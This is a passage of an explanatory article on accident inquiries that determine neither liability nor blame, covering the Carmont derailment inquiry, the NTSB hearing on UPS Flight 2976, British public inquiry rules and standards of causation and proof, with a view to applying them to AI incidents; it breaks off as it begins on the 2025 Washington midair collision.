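# Accident inquiries with no claimant or defendant, and their use for incidents involving advanced AI

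## Inquiries with no claimant and no defendant

An accident inquiry is an official investigation, with legal powers, into what happened in an accident and why. It does not decide lawsuits or try crimes. Governments hold such inquiries into air crashes, derailments, shipwrecks, fires and deaths at work or in custody, mainly to find out how to stop the same thing happening again. Here, "formal inquiry" means any of these, whether run by engineers or a judge. Some proposals for investigating failures of advanced AI systems now use the same model.

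### The Carmont derailment

On the morning of 12 August 2020, after torrential rain in north-east Scotland, a landslip blocked the railway south of Carmont, near Stonehaven, and halted the 06:38 train from Aberdeen to Glasgow. The train stood for about two and a half hours before a signaller sent it back north. On the way it ran into gravel that the rain had washed out of a trackside drain, derailed, hit a bridge parapet and went down an embankment. The crash killed the driver, the conductor and a passenger, and injured the other six people aboard. This account comes mostly from *Rail company sentenced for fatal crash and Fatal Accident Inquiry decision*, a statement by the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service (COPFS), Scotland's public prosecutor.

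The criminal court had to decide whether Network Rail, which owns the track, had breached the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as charged, and what the penalty should be. Network Rail pleaded guilty in September 2023, which settled the first question. Lord Matthews then fined the company £6.7 million, according to the Judiciary of Scotland's *HMA v Network Rail Infrastructure Ltd* (2023).

A civil court would instead have asked whether Network Rail owed the injured and the bereaved a duty of care, whether it broke that duty, and how much money they should get. No judge decided these questions for two bereaved people and five passengers, because their law firm settled their claims out of court for a total of nearly £1 million, as the BBC reported in *Stonehaven derailment*.

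The accident inquiry opened in January 2026. It was a fatal accident inquiry (FAI), the Scottish form of judicial inquiry into a death, and a sheriff, who is a judge of the local court, ran it. An Act of 2016 lists what the sheriff must find:

- when and where the death and the accident happened
- what caused each of them
- any precautions that someone could reasonably have taken and that might realistically have prevented them
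- any defects in a system of working that contributed
- any other relevant facts

The list does not include guilt or damages. In a determination issued on 4 November 2026, Sheriff Lesley Johnston found that the derailment could have been avoided if the construction firm Carillion had built the drain to the design it was given, and that Network Rail had "failed to ensure" that it did (Bestwick, 2026, *Derailment could have been avoided if drain built correctly, sheriff finds*).

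Carillion went into liquidation in January 2018, more than two years before the crash. The conviction and the seven settlements all concerned Network Rail. An inquiry doesn't need a defendant, solvent or not, so the sheriff could examine what the contractor did wrong without anybody suing it.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), a standing team of specialists, had published its own report long before the FAI finished, nineteen months after the crash, and made 20 recommendations. Johnston made none of her own and pointed to RAIB's 20, the "vast majority" of which the industry had already carried out, according to Forbes in *Fatal train derailment could have been avoided, inquiry finds*. The FAI therefore seems to have done little more to prevent another Carmont, but it did put the evidence before a judge in public. A RAIB inspector testified about the drain and the lack of any speed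 restriction on the train, and the court heard statements from the families, as The Independent reported in *Three killed in Stonehaven derailment suffered ‘unsurvivable injuries’*.

### Liability, parties and procedure

Liability is legal responsibility that a court can enforce by damages, penalty or punishment. Courts in Britain, the United States and most of the Commonwealth decide it by adversarial procedure, in which opposing sides choose the issues and the evidence, and a judge, sometimes with a jury, decides between them. The parties to a civil case are the claimant (in Scotland, the pursuer), who brings the claim, and the defendant (the defender), who has to answer it. Under inquisitorial procedure, the tribunal itself chooses the questions and gathers the evidence.

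"Party" has a second, confusing meaning in American accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, invites organisations, typically ones such as aircraft manufacturers, to join an investigation as "parties" if their staff or products were involved and they can lend qualified technical people. These parties are not litigants, and the board's regulations bar their representatives from holding a legal position or acting for claimants or insurers.

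*Dr Karen Duncan against the Lord Advocate* (2025), a medical case that the Court of Session decided on appeal, shows most clearly how far an inquiry's question can differ from a court's. A child of 20 months had died of complications of a kidney tumour and its treatment. Doctors had mistaken the lump in her abdomen for constipation. Duncan, a family doctor, saw her three and a half weeks before her death and did not send her back to the hospital, where a paediatrician had recently diagnosed constipation. An expert told the fatal accident inquiry (FAI) that a referral would have been reasonable, but accepted that, given the paediatrician's opinion, it was also reasonable on one view not to refer.

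In a negligence claim, that concession would have helped Duncan a great deal, because a doctor who picks one of several reasonable courses is not normally negligent. The sheriff still recorded the referral as a precaution that Duncan could reasonably have taken. Duncan asked the courts to strike out the finding, and lost. The judges held that the statute concerns what someone *could* have done, not what they ought to have done, so the test for medical negligence does not apply. They called FAIs "inquisitorial" and said that even a finding about a reasonable decision may lead a profession to rethink its habits. That is a sensible reading of the Act, though a doctor named in such a finding would understandably hear it as blame.

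"Accident" and "incident" also have technical meanings, which aviation has worked out most carefully. Under the international rules, an aircraft accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is seriously damaged, between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time the last person leaves the aircraft. This paraphrases *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), and leaves out the exceptions. An incident is a lesser event that affected safety or could have. A serious incident is one in which an accident nearly occurred, and it differs from an accident "only in the result", according to the aviation reference page *Reportable Incidents*. Investigators may learn as much from two airliners that miss each other by ten metres as from two that collide, but a civil court would usually have nothing to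 do after the near miss, since nobody has suffered a loss. In the NTSB's general rules, "accident" covers incidents and mishaps too.

### No claim to answer, but witnesses must still attend

A lawsuit begins when a claimant serves a written claim on a defendant, who must respond or risk losing by default. The claim determines what the two sides are arguing about. They can end the case at any time by settling, much as a guilty plea cuts a prosecution short.

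A formal inquiry begins because a statute requires one or an official decides to hold one. Scottish law, for example, requires a fatal accident inquiry (FAI) into a death at work unless the Lord Advocate, the head of the prosecution service, is satisfied that other proceedings such as a trial have already established the circumstances. Because nobody serves a claim, nobody can lose by failing to respond, and a company cannot end the inquiry by paying the families.

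An inquiry with no claimant or defendant can still compel people to cooperate. NTSB investigators can enter the accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, put witnesses on oath and question anyone with relevant knowledge. If a witness ignores a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over evidence), a federal court can enforce it. In Britain, an inquiry that ministers set up under statute can compel testimony and documents, but a non-statutory one has to rely on goodwill, as the Institute for Government explains in *Public inquiries*.

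Although the inquiry has no power to decide liability, prosecutors and claimants may be pursuing it over the same event, with the same witnesses. The Institute for Government notes that police investigations commonly delay public inquiries, partly because some witnesses would risk incriminating themselves by giving evidence. In the Carmont case, the criminal sentence came three years after the crash and the FAI determination came more than six years after it.

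### Four models

Formal inquiries follow four main models. The British examples share a good deal of law, but the people who run them have different training and powers.

| Model | Who leads | Powers | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Professional investigators in a standing technical body | Enter sites, take wreckage and records, question witnesses | Report on causes, with safety recommendations | NTSB (US); Air Accidents Investigation Branch (UK) |
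| Court-like formal investigation | A judge or senior lawyer, with assessors (specialist advisers) beside them | Summon witnesses and hear them on oath; suspend or cancel a ship's officer's certificate | Report on the casualty and its causes | *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry, 1987 |
| Public inquiry | A chair, often a judge, whom a minister appoints | Under the Inquiries Act 2005, compel testimony and documents | Report with findings and, usually, recommendations | Grenfell Tower fire, London, 2017 |
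| Inquiry into a death | A coroner in England and Wales (an inquest), sometimes with a jury; a sheriff in Scotland (an FAI) | Summon witnesses to a public hearing | Formal conclusions about the death, sometimes with proposals to prevent others | Carmont FAI, 2026 |

The shipping model fits this section's heading least well. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, the judge who held the formal investigation suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer. There was no claimant, but the two men temporarily lost the right to do their jobs and could reasonably have regarded the hearing as a kind of trial. In 1989 Britain set up a separate Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which now handles nearly all serious shipping accidents and has no power to suspend certificates.

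### Blame and liability in the statements of purpose

Most of these bodies work under similar governing texts that exclude certain purposes, though not always the same ones.

The broadest exclusions are in transport. The NTSB's regulations, at 49 CFR 831.4, describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" that are not meant to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for air accident investigation, makes prevention the "sole objective" and states that the purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability", as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*. The preface to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 02/2022 Carmont* (2022) uses almost the same wording and warns against using the report to assign fault.

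Section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* is narrower. An inquiry panel "is not to rule on, and has no power to determine" anyone's civil or criminal liability, but the section does not mention blame. Under its second subsection, the panel is not to hold back merely because readers may infer liability from the facts it finds. A public inquiry can therefore say that a named official ignored a warning and that people died as a result, provided it leaves the question of legal liability to a court. According to the Institute for Government, Jason Beer, a leading authority on such inquiries, counts "who is to blame" among the questions they exist to answer.

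The public often wants an inquiry to settle who was at fault. The government's explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* acknowledge a "strong feeling" to this effect after high-profile events. Before the Carmont FAI began, the train drivers' union Aslef said that the inquiry must hold those responsible to account, as The Independent reported in *Fatal accident inquiry into train crash which killed three due to begin*. By then a criminal court had convicted and fined Network Rail. A body that promises not to assign blame will disappoint some of the people it most needs to satisfy, even if the law defines its role that way.

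### From railway inspectors to the NTSB

Parliament created Britain's railway inspectors in 1840, under the Board of Trade, and they began looking into accidents the same year. They had no clear statutory powers to investigate and summon witnesses until 1871. Shipping inquiries were more judicial. The Merchant Shipping Act 1854 provided for formal investigations of wrecks before magistrates, who could deal with an officer's certificate at the same hearing. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in *About us*, traces its origins to a unit of the Royal Flying Corps founded in 1915. It is now an independent unit within the Department for Transport.

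The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliged a state to hold an inquiry into certain accidents to foreign aircraft on its territory, and in 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted Annex 13 to standardise the procedure. The no-blame principle developed later, according to the amendment record in ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). The record first lists the objective of an investigation as a subject in a 1975 amendment, and it dates a rule separating investigations from proceedings to apportion blame or liability to 1994. ICAO has kept revising the annex, most recently in 2026. In the United States, Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 with administrative ties to the new Department of Transportation. It cut those ties in 1974 because the board might have to criticise the department. Britain's railways had no separate safety investigator until the RAIB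 started work in 2005.

### Terms for AI systems

Applying this to AI requires a few more terms. A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numerical settings that a computer adjusted during training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The *developer* is the company that trains the model, which may not be the business that uses it. An *AI agent* is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as running programs, sending messages or changing files, whereas a simple chatbot only replies. Its *transcript* is the stored record of its inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning and tool use. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to causing it, so the term covers what aviation would divide into accidents and serious incidents.

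## Who asks the questions when there are no opposing sides

In an adversarial trial, the lawyers gather most of the evidence and the judge mostly listens. Each side finds its own witnesses and documents, questions the other side's witnesses to expose mistakes, gaps and lies (cross-examination), and then argues for the result its client wants. The method relies on self-interest, because a lawyer who misses a flaw in the other side's evidence may lose the case.

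Nobody can win or lose a formal inquiry, so the people running it have to ask the questions themselves. The inquiry's own lawyers ask most of them in a British public inquiry, while technical staff ask most of them at the NTSB.

### A British public inquiry, step by step

The minister who sets up the inquiry writes its terms of reference, the statement of what it must examine. As Browning (2024) explains in *Statutory public inquiries*, a House of Commons Library briefing, the terms set out the inquiry's subject, any particular facts the panel must determine, and whether it is to make recommendations. The only person the minister must consult about them is the chair, but some chairs also consult the public. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, who chaired the Grenfell Tower inquiry, held three meetings with residents, survivors and other interested groups in July 2017.

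The panel interprets its own terms of reference but has no power to go outside them, so a few words can change what it is able to do. The terms of the Infected Blood Inquiry, which examined how NHS patients came to receive contaminated blood, included the "nature, adequacy and timeliness" of the government's response. Its chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, took this to mean that he could keep the inquiry open after his final report to monitor whether the government carried out his recommendations. The Institute for Government points out that chairs whose terms lack such a phrase can't do this.

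Next the panel gathers evidence, mostly in writing. Under rule 9 of *The Inquiry Rules 2006*, it must send a written request to anyone whose statement or documents it wants, and a request for a statement must describe the matters to cover. It can then ask for more. If people refuse, the chair can order them to comply, and anyone who deliberately conceals a relevant document commits an offence. The maximum prison sentence in England and Wales is 51 weeks, according to Browning.

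Counsel to the inquiry, usually a senior barrister with a team of juniors, asks most of the questions at the hearings and is also the panel's chief legal adviser. The law firm Pinsent Masons says one reason for leaving the questions to counsel is the chair's independence. A judge who spent a morning attacking a witness's account could easily seem to have already decided against them.

By default, rule 10 of *The Inquiry Rules 2006* allows only counsel to the inquiry and the panel to question a witness. The chair can let the witness's own lawyer ask some questions afterwards. Other lawyers must apply, stating which issues they want to raise and whether those issues are new. If the issues are not new, the lawyer must explain why the chair should allow the questions.

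Most of these applications come from core participants. A chair can give this status to any person or organisation that may have played a direct and significant role in the events, has a significant interest in them, or may face serious criticism. Core participants can appoint a lawyer, see evidence before the public does, propose questions and read the report before publication. They also take on legal bills and publicity, and Pinsent Masons notes that some organisations would rather not have the status.

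The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry examined the prosecution of sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. Core participants proposed questions on its *Form of Request for Additional Questions at Oral Hearings* (2021), entering the topic, the question, its relevance to the witness and the documents involved. The inquiry's counsel then marked each question with one of three codes, showing whether counsel would ask it, the participant's own lawyer could ask it, or nobody would.

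Chairs differ in how much questioning they allow from participants' lawyers. For its October 2026 hearing, the Lampard Inquiry into deaths in mental health care in Essex kept to the default for most witnesses but planned to let a limited number of participants' lawyers question the experts directly, according to its *Protocol on the questioning of witnesses in oral hearings*. Barristers find this hard to plan for. 5 Essex Chambers' *Inquiries* (2025) warns that a participant's likely involvement is far less predictable than in other kinds of proceeding.

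Rule 11 of *The Inquiry Rules 2006* allows core participants to make opening and closing statements, where they can argue openly. For example, a company can use its closing statement to say that its supplier was at fault, and a family can say that both companies were. The chair then writes the report, after sending warning letters to anyone who may be criticised in it.

### The UPS Flight 2976 hearing

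UPS Flight 2976, a cargo jet, crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, killing its three crew and 12 people on the ground. The NTSB held an investigative hearing in Washington on 19 and 20 May 2026, while it was still investigating the crash. At such a hearing, the NTSB takes sworn testimony in public on issues its investigators have already picked out, and the final report covers much more.

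Congress has given the board a standing duty to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, so no politician wrote terms of reference for this investigation. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, the board's chair, Homendy (2026), said that the NTSB and the parties had settled the hearing's issues and witnesses at a conference a week earlier. Under the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Transportation* (2015), codified at 49 CFR Part 845, a party that does not mention an exhibit or an extra witness at this conference normally cannot introduce it later, so parties generally cannot surprise one another with new evidence as they might in court.

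The five parties were Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Teamsters union's airline division, the maintenance firm ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, and UPS. Witnesses could bring lawyers to advise them, although people in legal positions could not represent the parties.

Questioning followed a fixed order:

1. A technical panel of NTSB staff questioned the witnesses first.
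2. Each party's spokesperson then had up to five minutes, with time for a second round.
3. The board of inquiry, made up of Homendy and three other board members, followed.
4. The technical panel finished with any remaining questions.

Homendy told the parties that the board does not allow cross-examination "in the legal sense", or any questions about fault, litigation or liability, but that difficult questions should still be asked. A party also cannot object to evidence as a trial lawyer would. A spokesperson with a concern had to raise a hand, and Homendy's ruling was final.

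Boeing, UPS and the FAA had plenty to disagree about. A bearing in the pylon, which joins the engine to the wing, had failed after fatigue cracks weakened it. According to the local radio station Z93 Country (2026), the NTSB had reported that Boeing knew of four earlier failures of the same part, warned airlines in 2011 and recommended a new design. The FAA never made the new design mandatory, and the aircraft that crashed did not have it. Boeing could blame the FAA and UPS, UPS could blame Boeing and the FAA, and the FAA had to explain why it had not required the new design. All three answered questions about how they reported defects and passed on warnings.

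After a hearing, each party may send the board its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations. The party must send copies to the other parties, and the proposals go into the docket, the investigation's public file. They serve the same purpose as a closing speech, but a party's technical staff may write them and everyone else can check them line by line.

### "There are no parties"

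Lord Lane, then Lord Chief Justice, gave a well-known account of how an inquest differs from a trial in *R v South London Coroner, ex parte Thompson* (1982). At an inquest, he said, "there are no parties, there is no indictment, there is no prosecution". Nor is there a defence or a trial, only an attempt to establish facts. In a criminal trial the prosecution accuses, the accused defends and the judge keeps the balance between them. Lord Lane concluded that procedures and rules of evidence suited to one are unsuited to the other. The coroner in that case had to work amid strong feelings and vocal spectators, so Lord Lane knew that an inquest could feel like a contest.

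The shipping formal investigation fits his description poorly. Under *The Merchant Shipping (Formal Investigations) Rules 1985*, which were in force when the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, the Secretary of State served everyone who ought to be a party with a notice setting out the facts and the questions for the hearing. The Secretary of State was also a party, and came close to being a prosecutor, because government lawyers opened the case, called the first witnesses, framed the final questions and spoke last on the evidence. The other parties could cross-examine witnesses and call their own. Anyone who faced substantial criticism had to be given a chance to make a "defence", and a criticised officer could be allowed a final plea to keep his certificate.

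The consequences are also real, as the two *Herald* officers found. Under section 268 of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, the person holding the investigation can take away an officer's certificate, censure the officer and order a party to pay costs. Transport Malta's equivalent *Merchant Shipping Casualties Rules* explicitly make the owner, master and officers who receive the notice parties.

The procedure still has some features of an inquiry. Nobody claims damages, and nobody wins by default if a party stays away. The person in charge must report on what caused the casualty even when no certificate is at stake. It seems fairest to call the procedure an inquiry into the ship with an attached disciplinary trial of its officers, for whom Lord Lane's words are untrue.

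A public inquiry is harder to classify when bereaved families and companies bring opposing lawyers. In law it fits his description well, since neither group controls the issues or the witness list. But the families may want the inquiry to establish that a company knew of the danger, and the company may have spent heavily on lawyers to show that it did not. Both sides know that a civil or criminal case may follow.

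The limits on questioning can make this worse. *When Things Go Wrong*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes families whose lawyers had to submit their questions to counsel in advance. Many felt one stage removed from the proceedings and thought the five-day deadline for submitting questions left too little time to digest the evidence. One complaint was that lawyers should be able to ask questions themselves "rather than passing them on post-it notes". The inquiry team defended the arrangement as inquisitorial. The Institute for Government also reports the opposite criticism, that inquiries have become too legalistic and adversarial.

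These complaints are compatible because an inquiry can admit opposed lawyers and then stop most of them from speaking. The families then go through much of the strain of a trial, but their own lawyer cannot confront the witness. Lord Lane's description is accurate about who controls such a hearing, but it does not reliably show what the people there want.

### Untested evidence and narrow questions

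Without an opponent who badly wants to win, weak evidence may go untested. Counsel to the inquiry may be excellent, but loses nothing personally if a witness's convenient story holds up under questioning. An inquiry also answers only the questions in its terms of reference, so whoever writes them has a good deal of control over the findings.

The first worry applies only partly to the Louisville hearing, because Boeing, UPS and the FAA each had a reason to probe the others' accounts, as an opponent would. But *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), the NTSB's agenda for the hearing, lists 12 witnesses, all from the five parties, and the families were not among the questioners. If a fact embarrassed all five parties, only the board and its staff had much reason to press it. They may well have done so, since they asked questions both first and last, but this safeguard depends on their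 professionalism rather than anyone's self-interest.

In a public inquiry, the families' lawyers are often the ones motivated to question a witness, but under rule 10 they must go through counsel and the chair. Some filtering is necessary, because an inquiry with dozens of core participants could otherwise hear the same question dozens of times. The Essex inquiry's exception for experts looks like a reasonable compromise, since a specialist's opinion is hard to test through an intermediary who may not see which follow-up matters.

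Terms of reference are a more serious worry for public inquiries than for the NTSB, because ministers often commission inquiries into failures by the state. Browning records that in 2005 the Commons Public Administration Select Committee warned that the new Inquiries Act would let ministers influence an inquiry's operation as well as its form and membership. Another committee objected to ministers' powers to end an inquiry early and to restrict evidence. A House of Lords committee found in 2014 that the fears of interference had proved unfounded. According to the Institute for Government, no minister has ever removed a chair or terminated an inquiry.

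A minister who sets narrow terms of reference at the start has no need to interfere later, so a lack of interference is only partly reassuring. In 2017 a Commons committee proposed that MPs vote on the terms before a minister sets them, which the Act does not require.

Courts provide some outside control through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public decision was lawful. People have sought review of inquiries' terms of reference and of refusals to hold an inquiry. In February 2014 the High Court held that the Home Secretary's reasons for refusing an inquiry into the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, were too deficient to support the decision. The judges did not order an inquiry, but the government announced one five months later.

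Other safeguards apply during and after the hearings. Closing statements and proposed findings put rival explanations on the record, so readers can see which ones the final report does not address. Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. A statutory inquiry must take reasonable steps to let the public watch the proceedings and see a record of the evidence, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The NTSB's rules provide for a public docket of factual information, exhibits and the parties' proposals.

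Inquiries differ on whether to show participants the report before publication. In Britain, core participants can read it. Boeing and an airline association urged the NTSB to share its draft reports with the parties, as is international practice. In 2015 the NTSB declined to write this into its rules and left the matter to internal procedure.

The NTSB also accepts petitions for reconsideration. A party, or anyone else with a direct interest, can ask it to change its findings or probable cause by presenting new evidence or showing that the findings are wrong. The other parties have 90 days to comment. The board judges petitions itself and won't consider arguments it has already heard. After a 2006 crash in Indiana killed a pilot and four passengers, a man named Joshi challenged the board's reports and its rejection of his petition in a federal appeals court. The court ruled in 2015 that it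 had no jurisdiction over either, because a petition is just another stage of the investigation. A petition is therefore more useful for introducing new evidence than for challenging how the board judged evidence it already had.

The NTSB never officially closes an investigation, but a British public inquiry normally ends once its report goes before Parliament. People who think it got the answer wrong may therefore have to campaign for another. The infected blood and Post Office inquiries both followed earlier investigations that, in the Institute for Government's view, had failed to identify the underlying problem.

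### Cost and length

Public inquiries are expensive even though they have no opposing sides. Their average cost rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million in the following ten years, according to the Institute for Government, although inquiries do not record their costs consistently. The Institute estimates that total spending on completed inquiries between 1990 and 2024 was at least £1.5 billion in 2024 prices. Legal staff accounted for an average of 36% of the cost in a sample of inquiries that the National Audit Office examined.

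The Covid-19 inquiry had cost £204 million by the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). Government departments had spent another £111 million responding to it by the end of September 2025. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what all public inquiries had cost in the previous year. The minister replied that individual inquiries report their own costs, and gave examples (Hansard, 2026).

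Completed inquiries launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, with statutory ones taking twice as long as non-statutory ones. An inquiry into a minister's conduct took 45 days, while one into hospital deaths linked to low blood sodium took 13 years and three months. Much of the time can pass before anyone testifies. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first public hearing, partly because of a dispute with the Metropolitan Police over disclosure. The Institute for Government counted 22 inquiries under way or announced across the UK in autumn 2026, down from a record 27 in January.

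The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 18 months of an accident. At the end of the hearing on Flight 2976, it said it hoped to have answers by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). Its investigations are quicker than a pandemic inquiry partly because one crash is a much smaller subject than a government's handling of a pandemic. But the board also starts with permanent staff, written procedures and a legal duty to investigate, while each public inquiry has to find a chair, agree its terms and recruit a team before it can begin.

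## How an inquiry decides what caused an accident

The Carmont train would not have derailed if Carillion had built the drain as designed. It also would not have derailed if it had not rained, or if the train had stayed where it was instead of heading back north. An inquiry has to decide which of these facts to report as causes, and how sure it must be before reporting one.

### Causes and factors

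Investigators use several terms for causes, and agencies define them differently. An *immediate cause* is the event or condition that led directly to the accident, such as a train running into gravel. An *underlying factor* is a less direct cause, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch uses the term for weaknesses in management, organisation or regulation. A *contributing factor* is, loosely, anything that made the accident more likely or worse.

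The NTSB has to state a *probable cause*. Its investigators' manual defines this as the conditions or events that "most probably caused the accident to occur", meaning that the accident would not have happened without them. The term is unrelated to the police standard of the same name. The definition appears in a RAND study from 2000, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) quotes at length. The board can include as many conditions or events as it likes, even though the term is singular.

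The ATSB investigates air, sea and rail accidents, and it has explained its reasoning about causes in unusual detail. According to the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), it normally avoids the word "cause" altogether, because lawyers associate it with blame and philosophers still argue about what it means. It looks for contributing factors instead. In its definition, these are events or conditions that increased risk and without which at least one of the following is true:

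- the accident would probably not have happened
- the harm would probably not have happened or been as serious
- another contributing factor would probably not have existed

NASA uses "contributing factor" in a much weaker sense than Australian reports do. In NASA's sense, a contributing factor may have played a part, but removing it "would not by itself have prevented the occurrence". A reader of both could badly misjudge how much a factor mattered.

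The Australian definition grew out of two earlier attempts. Until 1983 the ATSB's predecessor named a single cause for each accident, and a tribunal criticised it for naming only a pilot's action when other things had also contributed. The agency then switched to listing "significant factors", but investigators mostly accepted only those with a near-certain link to the accident. Their lists consisted largely of broken parts and pilots' mistakes, and rarely included anything about the organisations behind them.

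Investigators sometimes discover dangers that did not contribute to the accident. When a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a runway in Bangkok in 1999, the ATSB found that the runway had no grooves to drain water. It did not think the lack of grooves had contributed to the accident, but reported it anyway because it could endanger another aircraft. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* now calls such dangers "other factors that increased risk". The category also includes factors that may have contributed, but for which there was too little evidence to tell.

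### Would it have happened anyway?

Most of these definitions depend on the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The investigator imagines the same events with one factor removed. If the accident would still have happened, the factor did not cause it. Investigators can't rerun a plane crash to check, so they rely on simulations, tests of similar equipment, records of earlier events and their own judgement. Something like a rerun may be possible with an AI system.

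Applied literally, the test counts too many events as contributing factors. The ATSB gives the example of a driver who arrives ten minutes late for work, so that the train leaves ten minutes late and hits a bus on a level crossing. The collision wouldn't have happened if the driver had been on time, but starting a train ten minutes late isn't dangerous. In another example, a crew takes off in a crosswind above their airline's limit and hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. Breaking the wind limit was dangerous, but had no meaningful connection with the collision. The ATSB counts neither the driver's lateness nor the breach of the wind limit as a contributing factor.

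The test can also miss causes. If two huntsmen independently shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, then under the test neither huntsman caused his death, because he would still have died if only one had fired. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed revising the test so that something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. The first huntsman's shot and the victim's position were together enough to kill him, and his position alone was not, so the shot was a cause. The same is true of the second shot. The ATSB notes that this version is more complicated, still doesn't solve every problem and has not been widely adopted by the courts.

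An investigator can test whether a fault caused a failure by asking whether repairing it would have prevented the failure. This test can mislead when there are two faults and either would have been enough. If an alarm has both a flat battery and a cut wire, repairing only one would not have made it sound, so an investigator who tested each fault separately would rule out both. It is more sensible to report that the alarm did not work and list both faults for repair.

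The test also has no stopping point. At Carmont, an investigator could trace the badly built drain to the contractor, then to the contract, and eventually to the Victorians' choice of where to put the railway. The ATSB tells its staff to continue, budget permitting, as long as they are still finding significant problems that some organisation could practicably fix. For instance, it might mention an industry-wide shortage of training pilots to explain an airline's poor training, but see little point in making a formal finding about the shortage because nobody could do much to fix it.

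Courts stop tracing causes at a different point than inquiries do because they want to know who is responsible. In a 1991 case, Australia's Chief Justice Mason said that courts look for causes to assign responsibility, whereas scientists and philosophers look for them to explain events. This is one reason two inquiries may name different causes for the same crash, as they did after the 1979 Erebus air disaster.

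### How sure does an inquiry have to be?

Civil courts usually decide facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that something is more likely than not. Inquests use the same standard, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that in England and Wales it applies even to conclusions of suicide or unlawful killing. The Inquiries Act sets no standard for public inquiries, but their chairs mostly use this one and can say when they are more certain. In his 2016 report on the Litvinenko poisoning, Sir Robert Owen was "sure" that two named men had carried it out, but found only that President Putin had "probably" approved it.

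Australian coroners also use the balance of probabilities, with a refinement from *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 adultery case. The more serious an allegation is, and the worse the consequences for the person accused, the better the evidence has to be. On the more widely accepted reading, the required probability stays at just over 50%. But a coroner who might believe a single witness about the date of a meeting would want more evidence before finding that somebody committed fraud.

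The ATSB sets a higher standard, defining "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66%. It borrowed this threshold from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007, after briefly using 75%. It wanted a standard above the civil one but well below "beyond reasonable doubt", which would have left it with very few findings about organisations.

The 67% threshold applies to each link in a chain of events, so confidence in the whole chain can be much lower. Suppose a badly designed shift roster left a ship's first mate fatigued, the fatigue led to a mistake, and the mistake caused the ship to run aground. Investigators need to be at least 67% confident that the roster led to the fatigue, and at least 67% confident that the fatigue led to the mistake. But the probability that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%. With four such links, it could be as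 low as about 20%. The ATSB thinks most links are stronger than the minimum, and if investigators are 90% sure of each of the two links, the figure is 81%. It accepts that for some remote factors it can say only that the accident "may" not have happened without them.

The ATSB argues for doing this because the changes that would prevent the most accidents often concern rosters, training systems and regulators, which are several steps away from the crash. If investigators had to connect each of these directly to the crash, they would often stop at the pilot. Once they stop finding contributing factors, they generally stop looking for other dangers too.

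Investigators fill in an evidence table for each important finding to guard against weak links. They list every relevant item of evidence, note its strengths and weaknesses, and mark whether it supports or opposes the finding. They must include contrary evidence. They test whether a possible factor existed, and then whether it influenced the accident or another contributing factor. A factor that existed but fails the second test may still go into the report if it matters for future safety.

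This method was publicly examined after an airliner crashed near Lockhart River, Queensland, on 7 May 2005, killing all 15 people aboard. Because there was no cockpit voice recording, the ATSB decided it did not have enough evidence to say that the two pilots had worked together poorly, though many experts might have thought this likely. It did find a chain of weaknesses from the flight deck through the airline to the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), the national regulator.

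At the inquest, CASA argued that 66% might be too low to identify the accident's causes reliably. The coroner objected that human behaviour is too unpredictable to measure so precisely. He also thought that factors of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof, as the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported. The ATSB replied that the figure is only a guide to what "probable" means, and that any standard of proof requires an estimate of likelihood. That seems right, but a bigger difficulty is that people misread the findings. CASA's chief executive said publicly that he did not accept that CASA had "caused the errors on the flight deck". The ATSB had not claimed this. It had found that weak oversight contributed to CASA's failure to notice problems in how the airline managed safety, and that those problems were connected to the pilots' actions through several further links.

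The NTSB's manual gives no percentage for how likely a cause must be to count as "probable". RAND researchers found that the word meant different things in different investigations. They also found that people inside and outside the agency demanded more certainty when an accident received more public attention.

### The Washington midair collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying south along Route 4, a low-level route on the official helicopter chart. The jet, American Airlines flight 5342, had been heading for runway 1 when the tower asked its pilots to land on runway 33 instead, and the new approach took it across the helicopter's path. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac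 River* (2026) describes how investigators determined the probable cause.

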